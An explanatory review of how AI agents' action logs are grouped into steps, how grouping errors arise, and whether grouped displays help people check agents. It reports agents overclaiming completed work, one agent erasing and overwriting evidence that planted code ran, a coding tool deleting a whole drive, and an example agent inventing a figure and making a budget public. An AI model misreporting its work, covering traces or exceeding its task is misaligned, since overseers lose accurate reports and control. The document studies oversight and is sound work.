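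*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate computers. People labeled every action in recorded runs of 305 tasks, such as building a workbook, a report and a presentation from the same data. On average, a task had 9.2 subgoals and a run had 55.1 actions. For each action, annotators recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was achievable, and whether the action advanced or completed it. They found that 98.3% of actions targeted just one subgoal, and independent annotators agreed almost perfectly on the target (kappa = 0.987).

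DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not the agents, wrote these subgoals, and people corrected them. The researchers skipped any task whose subgoals did not depend on one another in order, and told annotators to assign each action only to the previous action's subgoal or the next subgoal in the list. This scheme could not record an agent returning to an earlier subgoal or working on two at once. So the 98.3% shows that people can match actions to a fixed, ordered list, but not that agents' work naturally follows one.

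The instructions allowed annotators to mark an action as serving no subgoal, but the published shares for actions with one, two, three and four subgoals add up to 100%. Either nobody used that option or the figures leave those actions out, so the benchmark's headline number can't be used to estimate how often something like event 12 happens. Stray actions do occur. In one run, Claude Opus 5 took 59 actions in a row without making any progress on its subgoals.

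Agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals and never attempted 23.1%. The rest were unfinished or impossible. Many of the unattempted subgoals probably came after one where the agent got stuck, since each subgoal depended on the one before it. Like a list of subgoals, a declared plan can include steps that have no matching events in the log.

### Inferred groups can invent a purpose

Grouping the log from outside avoids trusting the agent, but the program that infers the groups may assign a purpose that nobody had. GPT-4o did this when it labeled an agent's walk to the dining room "moving toward the washing machine".

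A program can list intentions that the agent never stated, even when it only has to copy down what the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to list the intentions in agents' messages, then checked 50 messages by hand. Of the 171 intentions it listed, 33 (19%) were not in the text. Some came from descriptions of a fix, which the model misclassified as the agent's next steps. Events contain less information about purpose than messages do, so labels inferred from events alone could be less accurate.

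An outside reader may also be too generous. The same model judged whether actions in the log supported claims in the agents' reports. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person accepted 36%. In 37 of their 44 disagreements, the model credited the agent with something the person didn't find in the log. A stronger model would probably do better, but a model's reading isn't guaranteed to be stricter than the agent's own account.

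A program's prompt can also push a model to invent a purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' prompt for their automatic judge asks for at least one subgoal for each action "where possible", which makes "tell Dana" the easiest answer for event 12.

### Comparing declared steps with recorded effects

Declared steps contain the agent's account of its purpose, and the log contains evidence of what happened. A program can keep both and compare them:

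1. Take the steps from the plan or to-do list, including any later changes.
2. Match events to steps, leaving an event unmatched if no step calls for it.
3. Attach the recorded effect to each step, such as a changed cell or a sent message.
4. Flag steps without events, events without steps, and results that nothing in the log confirms.

| Declared step | Events | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoices | 1–2 | Search results appear |
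| Enter the first total | 3–7 | 1200 in the sheet, matching the extracted text |
| Enter the second total | 8–11 | 950 in the sheet; the extraction produced no text |
| Tell Dana | 13–14 | Message sent |
| None | 12 | Anyone with the link can open the budget |

Process miners have compared recorded events with expected steps for years, a practice they call conformance checking. For example, an alignment of hospital events with nurses' activities left some events unmatched and inserted steps that had no event. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend a similar comparison for agents, in a display that would show planned steps beside their matching actions and mark outcome claims that no action had verified. Mittal and colleagues suggest organizing actions by goals and subgoals, with screenshots or short replays as evidence.

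Choosing what counts as a match is difficult. If "tell Dana" covers anything that might help Dana read the budget, the permission change matches that step and isn't flagged. If a step covers only the actions its wording names, opening the sheet in event 6 becomes a false alarm. Lia and Dipta's program avoids many false alarms by flagging an agent only for making changes in applications that the task didn't require, never for reading. That rule would miss the permission change in event 12, because the task did require the spreadsheet application. A rule that also checked the kind of change could catch it, since the task called for new figures in the budget but not new permissions.

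The evidence so far supports the parts of this approach more than the whole. OSWorld-Pro's best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, matched actions to subgoals nearly as well as a human reviewer, with an F1 of 97.0 out of 100 compared with 98.4. It was much worse at deciding whether an action had made progress, at 74.7 compared with 94.1. That gap is a reason to check effects directly. Lia and Dipta's program, which checks calls and database states, correctly classified all 21 test runs with known outcomes, and two language models that read whole runs agreed with at least 95% of its judgments. None of these studies tested the full comparison on agents' own declared plans.

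The comparison is also only as reliable as the record of effects. In the module shadowing tests, one agent deleted a marker file that proved the planted code had run, and in another trial it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. The final state of the workspace was misleading in both trials, but independent file-system logs preserved the evidence. File logs would still not capture event 12, so the program would need the API call or the spreadsheet service's record of who can open the file to fill in the last row of the table.

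## The errors that automatic grouping makes

Automatic grouping makes at least eight kinds of mistakes that someone comparing an agent's steps with its recorded effects needs to look for. The invoice log can illustrate all of them. The reference is again the four steps grouped by goal: events 1–7, 8–11, 12 and 13–14.

| Error | Example in the invoice log |
|---|---|
| Shifted boundary | Opening message B (event 8) joins the first invoice's step, giving 1–8 and 9–11 |
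| Merge | Events 1–11 become one step |
| Split | Events 1–7 become two steps, 1–4 and 5–7 |
| Event under the wrong task | Event 12 goes under a separate request to publish a price list |
| Overstated label | "Entered both totals" for events 1–11 |
| Failure smoothed away | "Typed the second figure" for events 8–11 |
| Invented purpose | "Gave Dana access" for event 12, when the agent changed the setting out of habit |
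| Absorbed action | "Told Dana" for events 12–14 |

### Events in the wrong group

A merge removes a boundary between steps, and a split adds one. A shift keeps the number of steps the same but puts some events on the wrong side of a boundary. When a step is very short, a small shift can have the same effect as a merge. If a program moves the boundary after event 7 by one event, both invoices still have recognizable steps. But if it moves the boundary after event 11 by one event, the permission change joins the work on the second invoice and no longer has its own step.

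A program can also assign an event to the wrong task even when it places every boundary correctly. Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 of their program's decisions on the spliced recordings. In 2.4%, it confused tasks that shared a workspace, such as two analyses in the same notebook file. In another 2.5%, it grouped the screen recorder's start-up and screenshot events into a task that nobody had done. An agent's harness could cause the same problem if the log includes its housekeeping events.

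### Labels that mislead

The label "Entered both totals" is false because 950 was a guess. "Typed the second figure" is true but leaves out the failed extraction. A reviewer can catch the false label by comparing it with its events, but catching the incomplete one also requires checking what the label leaves out.

A label can reasonably omit some events. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of errors in research agents' trajectories, annotators did not count failed searches or recovered mistakes as errors in themselves. If a second extraction tool had read invoice B, a label could reasonably omit the first attempt. But the invoice agent never recovered from event 10. Event 11 only looks like a recovery because it puts a number where the total should be.

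Invented purposes have a different cause. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) had one model summarize each action on a website or phone and a second model infer the user's overall intent from the summaries. The first model kept adding its own interpretations, so the researchers gave it a separate "speculative intent" field for them and discarded whatever it wrote there.

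The second model also added unsupported details. Its training examples had paired incomplete summaries with complete statements of intent, which taught it to fill gaps. When the researchers removed the unsupported details from those statements, precision (here the share of facts in the model's output that were in the true intent) rose from 0.756 to 0.814. In a check of 20 outputs, four still contained invented details, such as a claim that the user had selected an item they hadn't. The models were small and are now old, so current ones probably invent less, but any model trained on labels with details missing from the log could have the same problem.

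Sometimes the log contains no trace of what the user was trying to do. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone whose task is to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there are none. The log contains a search and no deletion, so the best label would be "Searched for emails from this sender", although it leaves out the intended deletion.

### Consequential actions in harmless steps

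An event's size is a poor guide to its importance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. When grouping absorbs such an event into a larger step, it has usually merged steps that should be separate, but this can also happen when every boundary is right.

In November 2025, a user reported that Google's coding tool Antigravity had deleted an entire drive while trying to clear a project's cache. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* gives the command, which removed everything on the drive instead of one folder. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). A program that groups actions by purpose could have put this command in its own step, labeled "clear the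 project cache". The grouping and the stated purpose would both have been correct, but the label would have left out the lost drive. This user could notice an empty drive without reading any log, but the owner of the budget sheet might never notice a changed permission.

Rating each event's risk before grouping could prevent some absorption. In Magentic-UI, the agent system with an editable plan, developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, and scrolling never is. A click may be, so a language model decides whether the user must approve it. Mozannar and colleagues use these marks to determine when the system must ask for approval, but a grouping program could also use them to keep risky events separate.

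A check for irreversible actions alone might miss event 12, since the agent could switch the permission back. *WebGuard* (2025), a project on screening the actions of web agents, assigns risk levels that also depend on who is affected. The lowest level covers minor, reversible actions that affect only the user, such as adding an item to a cart. Opening a budget to anyone with the link wouldn't fall in that level.

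### Grouping errors, wording errors and false statements

An error is in the wording if rewriting the step's label would fix it, and in the grouping if fixing it would require moving an event. The label "Entered both totals" only needs rewording, while a step that ends after event 8 needs a new boundary. Either repair works for the absorbed permission change. A program could give event 12 its own step or label events 12–14 "opened the budget to anyone with the link and wrote to Dana".

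A wording error can cause harm even when the grouping is correct. Long-running agents often replace their older history with a summary. In one case from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the summary listed $531.00 for a person, which didn't match the transactions in the log, and the agent used the wrong figure in its final sum.

A false statement by the agent differs from a grouping error because it is part of what happened. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents for unfaithful reports, defines a false completion report with two yes-or-no judgments. The report is unfaithful if the log does not support the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, but the final report claims or strongly implies that it did, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone.

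The same two questions apply to a program's labels, but the remedy differs. Suppose the agent's message in event 13 falsely tells Dana that both totals came from the invoices. A good program would keep that sentence in the log and label the event "told Dana that both totals came from the invoices". If it labeled events 1–11 "entered both totals from the invoices", it would repeat the agent's false statement as fact and make a wording error of its own.

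Programs that copy labels from agents' reports would often label incomplete work as complete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

### MAP's disagreements with people

The evaluation of MAP, a scheme that labels every event at four levels, provides the most detailed count of grouping errors. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues annotated 30 logs containing 2,342 events by hand, with a kappa of 0.79 on the pilot logs, then compared their annotations with MAP's output on the same logs.

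The table shows how often MAP and the annotators gave an event the same method, such as "search" or "edit". The percentages are averages across logs.

| Source | Logs | Events | Same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 10 | 534 | 82.6% |
| Blind people | 5 | 324 | 81.6% |
| An agent doing the same everyday tasks | 5 | 308 | 93.0% |
| AgentNet, human demonstrations | 5 | 198 | 73.9% |
| AgentSynth, synthetic agent logs | 5 | 978 | 63.4% |
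| All | 30 | 2,342 | 79.5% |

The averages don't show how much results varied between logs. The standard deviation for AgentNet was 41.7 points, so MAP must have got almost every method wrong in at least one of the five logs. One misplaced boundary can cause this in a short log, because every event in a step receives the same label.

The researchers inspected 136 method-level errors, of which 38.2% were shifted boundaries, 36.8% were merged steps, 18.4% were split steps and 6.6% were wrong methods within the right boundaries. MAP merged steps twice as often as it split them, and merging is worse for someone checking an agent. MAP's rule against starting a new step for checks, corrections or retries probably contributes to the merging.

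That rule also limits what the evaluation can detect. If the annotators' own segmentation rules also kept corrections inside the surrounding step, MAP and the annotators would hide the same failures, and the comparison would count this as agreement.

Errors in the lower-level labels, which describe what each event acted on and what changed, hardly predicted errors at the method level. MAP got the method level wrong for 36.2% of events with a lower-level error and 37.3% of events without one. In 642 cases, the lower-level labels were right and the method level was wrong. A program can therefore describe events correctly but group them badly, though the correct descriptions still help a reader who opens a badly grouped step.

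These figures imply that MAP got the method level wrong for about 37% of all events, well above the 20.5% suggested by the average across logs. The long AgentSynth logs probably explain much of the gap, because they had the lowest agreement and supplied 978 of the events. The average across logs therefore understates the errors in long runs. The higher figure may also include errors in other parts of the method-level label, such as the item involved.

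MAP could answer "unknown" when the log had too little evidence for a label. Across 540 logs, it gave a defined label to 99.2% of the fields that have a fixed list of labels. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the lists cover most computer use, but it may also mean that MAP gives aimless events labels that sound purposeful.

### Where Task Model Induction weakens

Jiang and colleagues break down Task Model Induction's errors by what the person was doing at the time, whereas MAP's evaluation sorts errors by type. They marked where behaviors such as correcting an error occurred in the 38 recorded human sessions, and a person verified the marks. They counted a group under a behavior if that behavior took up more than a third of the group.

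GPT-5.5 then judged whether the log supported each group's start and end points, and whether the group's step descriptions were accurate and included only what was in the log.

| Behavior | Sessions with it | Boundaries supported | Descriptions accurate | Nothing invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stretches | n/a | 79.0% | 79.9% | 81.7% |
| Task switching | 61% | 67.4% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Trial and error | 66% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 80.3% |
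| Backtracking or revision | 53% | 60.6% | 84.8% | 87.9% |
| Exploratory search | 87% | 60.2% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| Error correction | 89% | 59.6% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Redundant repetition | 84% | 55.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |

Boundaries were less reliable for every kind of untidy behavior. Jiang and colleagues explain that repair and exploration have no clear finished product to mark where a group ends. Descriptions were less affected in some cases. Redundant repetition had the worst boundaries but nearly normal descriptions, perhaps because a fifth attempt at something is easy to describe without knowing which group it belongs to.

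Automatic grouping is about twice as likely to produce a group with an invented step or detail when the actor is fixing a mistake. In those stretches, 35.7% of the judged groups contained one, compared with 18.3% in clean stretches.

These percentages depend on the judge. Across all groups, GPT-5.5 accepted 66.7% of the boundaries and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 82.7%. The breakdown by behavior exists only for GPT-5.5, and no human grouping served as the reference. Some of the drop might come from the judge, which could make more errors on messy stretches, as the grouping program does. But the difference between clean and messy stretches is large, and it fits the finding that the program's incoherent groups were mostly repair loops, checking, setup work and returns from interruptions.

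Early mistakes can also persist, because when the program merges two intentions into one activity, later stages never divide it. Such errors affected about 6% of the groups in the tree of objectives. Mistakes near the top of the tree were rarer but spread further. When a parent group had the wrong scope, 83% of the smaller groups under it also failed, compared with 24% elsewhere. In MAP, an error in one event's description does less damage because the model consults the raw events again when it chooses methods.

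Broader groups can hide this weakness. The variant of Task Model Induction that built both trees in a single pass had 80.0% of its boundaries accepted because it absorbed the repair loops into larger groups. But it produced only 6.0 fully valid groups per session, compared with 11.5 for the full version.

The evidence so far suggests that automatic grouping is least reliable where people checking a log most need it. A mistake in events 1–7 of the invoice run would matter little to someone checking it, because the extraction worked and the figure has a source. They need accurate steps from event 10 onward, where the agent failed, guessed and did something nobody had requested. The breakdown by behavior comes from human sessions, though, and agents may correct themselves less often. MAP's good result on one agent's everyday tasks suggests that agents' logs can be easy to group when the work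 goes smoothly, which is also when users have the least reason to check them.

### Differences of granularity

Many of these errors are arguably only differences of granularity. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe a log in which someone opened one browser, closed it, switched to another and searched. The annotator divided this into several procedures, while MAP grouped it as one search. Both groupings are reasonable. People also disagree about purposes. In earlier work that Cohen and colleagues cite, people's own statements of intent matched in only 80% of web logs and 76% of phone logs.

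Small shifts can also come from differing conventions. *AgentAtlas* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents, asked models to find the first decision that made a run unrecoverable. Many answers were off by one step, possibly because the models marked where the problem became visible, while the reference marked the decision that caused it. In the invoice log, one reader might say the trouble started with the failed extraction and another with the guess.

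A grouping that is useful but too fine can score almost as badly as random marks. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), Jingxi Wei had coding agents declare each new theory about the cause of a bug, so that every declaration marked a boundary. Wei then removed the declarations from 13 logs and tried to mark where the theory had changed, using only the commands and their outputs. Wei placed 62 marks, and 24 of the 40 real boundaries had a mark within one step, compared with about 11.5 for random placement. But the Pk score was 0.452, barely better than the 0.488 for random marks, because Pk penalizes extra boundaries heavily.

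Differences in granularity can't explain why 16 of the 40 boundaries went unmatched even with 62 marks. In a separate test, a model had to match correctly divided stretches of a log to a list of the theories the agent had held. It was right 48.4% of the time, against 22.2% by chance. So although MAP seldom chose the wrong method name from its short list, naming the exact purpose of a correctly bounded step can still be hard.

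Two groupings differ only in granularity if every step in the coarser one consists of whole steps from the finer one. Merges and splits, which together make up 55.2% of the errors in MAP's inspected sample, can meet this condition. Shifted boundaries can't, because they move part of one step into a neighboring step. Many one-event shifts are harmless differences in convention, but a shift is serious if the event that moves is a failure or a permission change.

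Filing an event under the wrong task is an error at any granularity, and so is giving an aimless event a purpose. "Entered both totals" is false whether it covers two events or eleven. Absorbed actions and smoothed failures are harder to classify because their boundaries may fit inside a coarser grouping. For example, a single step for events 8–14 labeled "finished the budget update" would be a fair summary if the agent had read the second invoice and left the sheet's permissions alone. But the agent made up a number and made the budget public, and the label would hide both.

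## What grouped logs do to the people who check them

A grouping error does little harm if the person reading the steps notices it. The argument for showing people steps instead of the raw log is that the log is too long to check, while the steps are shorter and keep whatever would reveal a mistake. If that is true, people reading the steps should catch as many mistakes as people reading the log, in much less time.

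Raw logs are long. The 3,973 coding-agent logs measured in *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) averaged 35,664 lines. Most of a log is also irrelevant to any particular check. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers read 96 runs by web agents and marked the events that someone would need to verify the final answer. Only 25.2% of the 1,177 events qualified. The rest included scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts. Developers rarely read everything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

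Grouped logs are clearly shorter than raw ones. Graphectory Viewer, which draws each log as a graph and merges repeated actions, uses an average of 34.5 boxes per log. But a group can be short because it omits details the reader needs. Anthropic changed Claude Code to show lines such as "Read 3 files", which users can expand, instead of the names of the files it had read. According to *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, developers objected that they needed the names for security checks and to catch mistakes early.

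### Reasonable steps and wrong answers

In three Microsoft Research studies published in February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether grouped displays reveal mistakes. Each study had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, which has collapsible plan steps.

In one study, people ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task were wrong. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway. The study had no comparison group reading a raw log, so it shows that people miss errors in a grouped display, but not whether they would have found more in a raw log.

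Another study compared three summaries of finished runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. Another, the citation version, explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. The third was a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The full Magentic-UI display was also available. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the aquarium study, judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

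| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so the checklist beat the flowchart by only six judgments. Each summary was also tested on its own tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier.

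When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart of the invoice run would probably get the same response, because a careful person would also find the invoices, enter both totals and tell Dana. The mistake is in how the agent carried out one of those steps.

Participants ranked the full display first for helping them check an answer and the flowchart last. But they liked the full display least overall, so people may not choose to use the display they find most helpful for checking.

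### Faster and more confident

For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full display. The combined interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

The paper measures the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by their standard deviation:

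g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / standard deviation

J is a multiplier slightly below 1 that corrects the standardized difference for small samples. For example, people took an average of 229.6 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 270.8 seconds with the old one. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives −0.67, and multiplying that by J gives −0.65.

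| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Of these three intervals, only the one for confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The published averages also imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help people catch more errors, though they were more confident when they missed one. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the old interface.

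The checklist may have contributed to this. The researchers marked the requirements by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark. Participants also tended to check the parts with clear answers, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

The studies have other limits. All participants worked at one large technology firm and had some experience with agents. People made the summaries by hand, and automatic ones could be worse. Participants in the final study could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Both interfaces grouped the agent's actions, so the results don't show how groups compare with raw logs, though they do undermine the assumption that groups keep whatever would reveal a mistake.

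People can also be overconfident without grouped logs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write small programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the other 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time went into the repair, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that faster checking is better.

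### Four displays that helped

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. Its system, VibeTrace, shows each subtask as a card containing a graph of the agent's actions, with failures in red. Clicking an action opens its record. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. They used VibeTrace for half of the questions and a coding agent's ordinary text output for the other half. With VibeTrace they were more accurate and took less than half as long, averaging 44.0 seconds per question compared with 99.7.

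Jyu and colleagues had five people search sets of 25 logs for patterns such as a command repeated at least 20 times or an output longer than 20,000 characters. Participants found 2 of 25 patterns with a command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with Graphectory Viewer. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have improved the Graphectory Viewer results. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks may favor visual search.

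*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger that summarizes each message in an agent's log in one sentence and shows how the code changed during the run. Six people used the debugger, and six read raw logs. The two groups understood an agent's run about equally well, scoring 67% with the debugger and 64% with raw logs. The debugger's users did better at finding bugs in the agents' own software, with 6 correct answers out of 10 compared with 2 out of 12. The paper reports that the difference was statistically significant for both bugs. But for each bug, three of five debugger users answered correctly, compared with one of six log readers, and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives p = 0.24.

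HANSEL picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and shows them as live pages. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and an interface that showed the answer, its source links and the agent's actions. HANSEL reduced the average time for a correct result from 168 seconds to 130. Their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, but the gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants gave the right answer 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 times out of 28 without it.

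| Display | People | What they had to find | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | What happened, where it went wrong and why | 76% | 95% |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | A log containing a given pattern | 8% | 84% |
| AgentStepper | 12 | The bug that made an agent fail | 17% | 60% |
| HANSEL | 14 | The right answer to the user's question | 75% | 82% |

### Finding a bug and judging an answer

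The three large gains came when participants answered questions about a log's contents or the cause of a failure. In HANSEL and the final Microsoft study, participants instead judged whether an answer was right. People looking for a bug already know something went wrong, so groups help them skip the parts that worked. People judging an answer don't know whether it contains an error, and a tidy list of steps gives them a reason to stop looking.

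This suggests that the two jobs need different groupings, but the difference depends on the question rather than the person's profession. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could all program, yet they missed most of the defects when the code seemed finished and readily identified the faulty code only when a failed check exposed the problem.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this division. It presents Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a graph. Twenty regular users of agents judged whether runs had succeeded, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only the chat, a progress checklist and the result. They understood the runs and detected errors better with the graph, even though it showed the process, as the Microsoft flowchart did.

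Part of the explanation may be that each box in Trace2Flow shows an operation's input and output data. In one run, the user asked the agent to add only new customer reviews to a sheet, but it added all of them. Someone could find this error by comparing the request with the data. Participants succeeded mainly when they compared several sources in this way. Another possible explanation is that every run they judged contained an error, so anything that made them more suspicious would have raised their scores.

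A developer who wants to know why the budget contains 950 needs to see events 8–11 of the invoice log in full, including the error message, but could ignore event 12. The user needs to know whether the budget is right and whether the agent changed anything else. A checklist made by comparing the agent's steps with their recorded effects would show the user the first total as confirmed, the second as unknown and the permission change as unrequested.

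A checklist of only what the user asked for would leave out the permission change. HANSEL looks for pages that support the answer, so it would probably leave out the change too. The flowchart comparison, the final Microsoft study and the HANSEL study all used tasks in which the agent looked something up, so they don't show whether people notice unrequested changes.

### Links from steps to events

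The simplest remedy is to let people open any step and see its events, as VibeTrace and Graphectory Viewer do. Each step also has to link to what the agent saw. HANSEL restores the filters, search terms and scroll position on each page, because an ordinary web link would often open the page without them. Participants using HANSEL finished half of their correct checks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 with the other interface.

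Links only help people who follow them. The final Microsoft interface linked every requirement to evidence, but people caught no more errors with it. In the comparison of summaries, some participants didn't open all the screenshots when one piece of evidence had several. Some of HANSEL's users checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. If the invoice log had a step called "tell Dana" with a link to events 12–14, a user would have no particular reason to open the link.

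### Labels from recorded effects

A label that describes what changed could give the user a reason to check the step. For example, a user is much more likely to look closely at "opened the budget to anyone with the link" than at "tell Dana".

A bug in the AgentStepper study shows why effects are better evidence than messages. The agent's tool reported success, but its change never reached the code. AgentStepper had recorded the code at each point, so its users could see that nothing had changed. This was one of the two bugs that three of five AgentStepper users found, compared with one of six people reading logs.

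Software can also label actions based on their commands. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) uses fixed rules to label an agent's actions as discovery, reading, writing or execution, and an action can have several labels. In one pair of runs on the same bug, the labels showed that one agent had tested its edits repeatedly and the other had not tested them at all. Kawamoto and colleagues haven't yet measured how accurate the labels are or tested the display with users.

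When a language model writes the labels, its instructions can forbid guesses. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), the model must describe observable actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct. But a model may not follow such instructions perfectly. HANSEL's model had to select the content on each page that supported the agent's answer, and annotators rejected 86 of its 532 selections. Some of the rejected selections were the model's own reasoning rather than text from the page.

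Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers before building VibeTrace. The developers questioned whether summaries written by agents were reliable, and preferred displays of actions they could observe.

### What the agent did not find or do

A list of steps normally includes only what happened, so people can overlook a missing result. One participant in the comparison of summaries preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries conveyed unjustified confidence. The final interface also distinguished requirements that the evidence contradicted from those for which the agent had found no evidence. The second total in the invoice log is a case of missing evidence.

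Missing evidence can be visible without a separate list. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum and answered from "domain knowledge" without consulting a page. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for that answer, which should make a user suspicious. *GenMem* (2026), a system that builds a memory from agents' past runs, similarly instructs its model to mark a run as low-evidence if it contains only a final answer, instead of inventing a procedure.

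The evidence that this helps people catch errors is weak. The checklist scored best in the comparison of summaries, but on different tasks, and participants didn't catch more errors with the final interface, which had the same feature. Making the list complete is also difficult. Participants in the final study couldn't tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough, and two worried that a short list of assumptions meant some were missing. For the invoice run, "second total not found" is easy to generate because the user had asked for two totals. A program would have more trouble detecting that the agent should have asked Dana's permission, or warned the user about a cost, if the request never mentioned it.

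### Events that stay outside groups

Software can also keep certain events ungrouped, however short the user wants the list to be. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) applies a similar rule to summaries that a model uses to diagnose an agent's errors. It summarizes each action at three lengths and requires the model to keep limits, plans and prohibitions in all three.

Anthropic's product lead for Claude Code defended the choice to shorten its display as a way to focus attention on file changes and command output. That makes sense for many users, but the developers who objected had a point, because an agent can do something important without changing anything, such as opening a file of passwords.

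Events 10, 11 and 12 of the invoice log would stay separate if the program never grouped failed commands, numbers without a recorded source, or changes to who can read a file. The program can easily detect the failure from the command's result and the permission change from the API call. Recognizing that 950 has no source is harder, because the program has to trace where each number came from. Too many such rules would recreate the raw log, so repeated failures of the same command could share one entry with a count.

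None of the user studies tested such rules separately. VibeTrace shows failures in red, but participants saw this along with all its other features, so the effect of the color alone is unknown.

*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that a visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task immediately before had a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect does fade this quickly, a red mark on the failed extraction might lead a user to question the 950 in the next event. It would be unwise to rely on that mark for the permission change after that, so event 12 should have its own.
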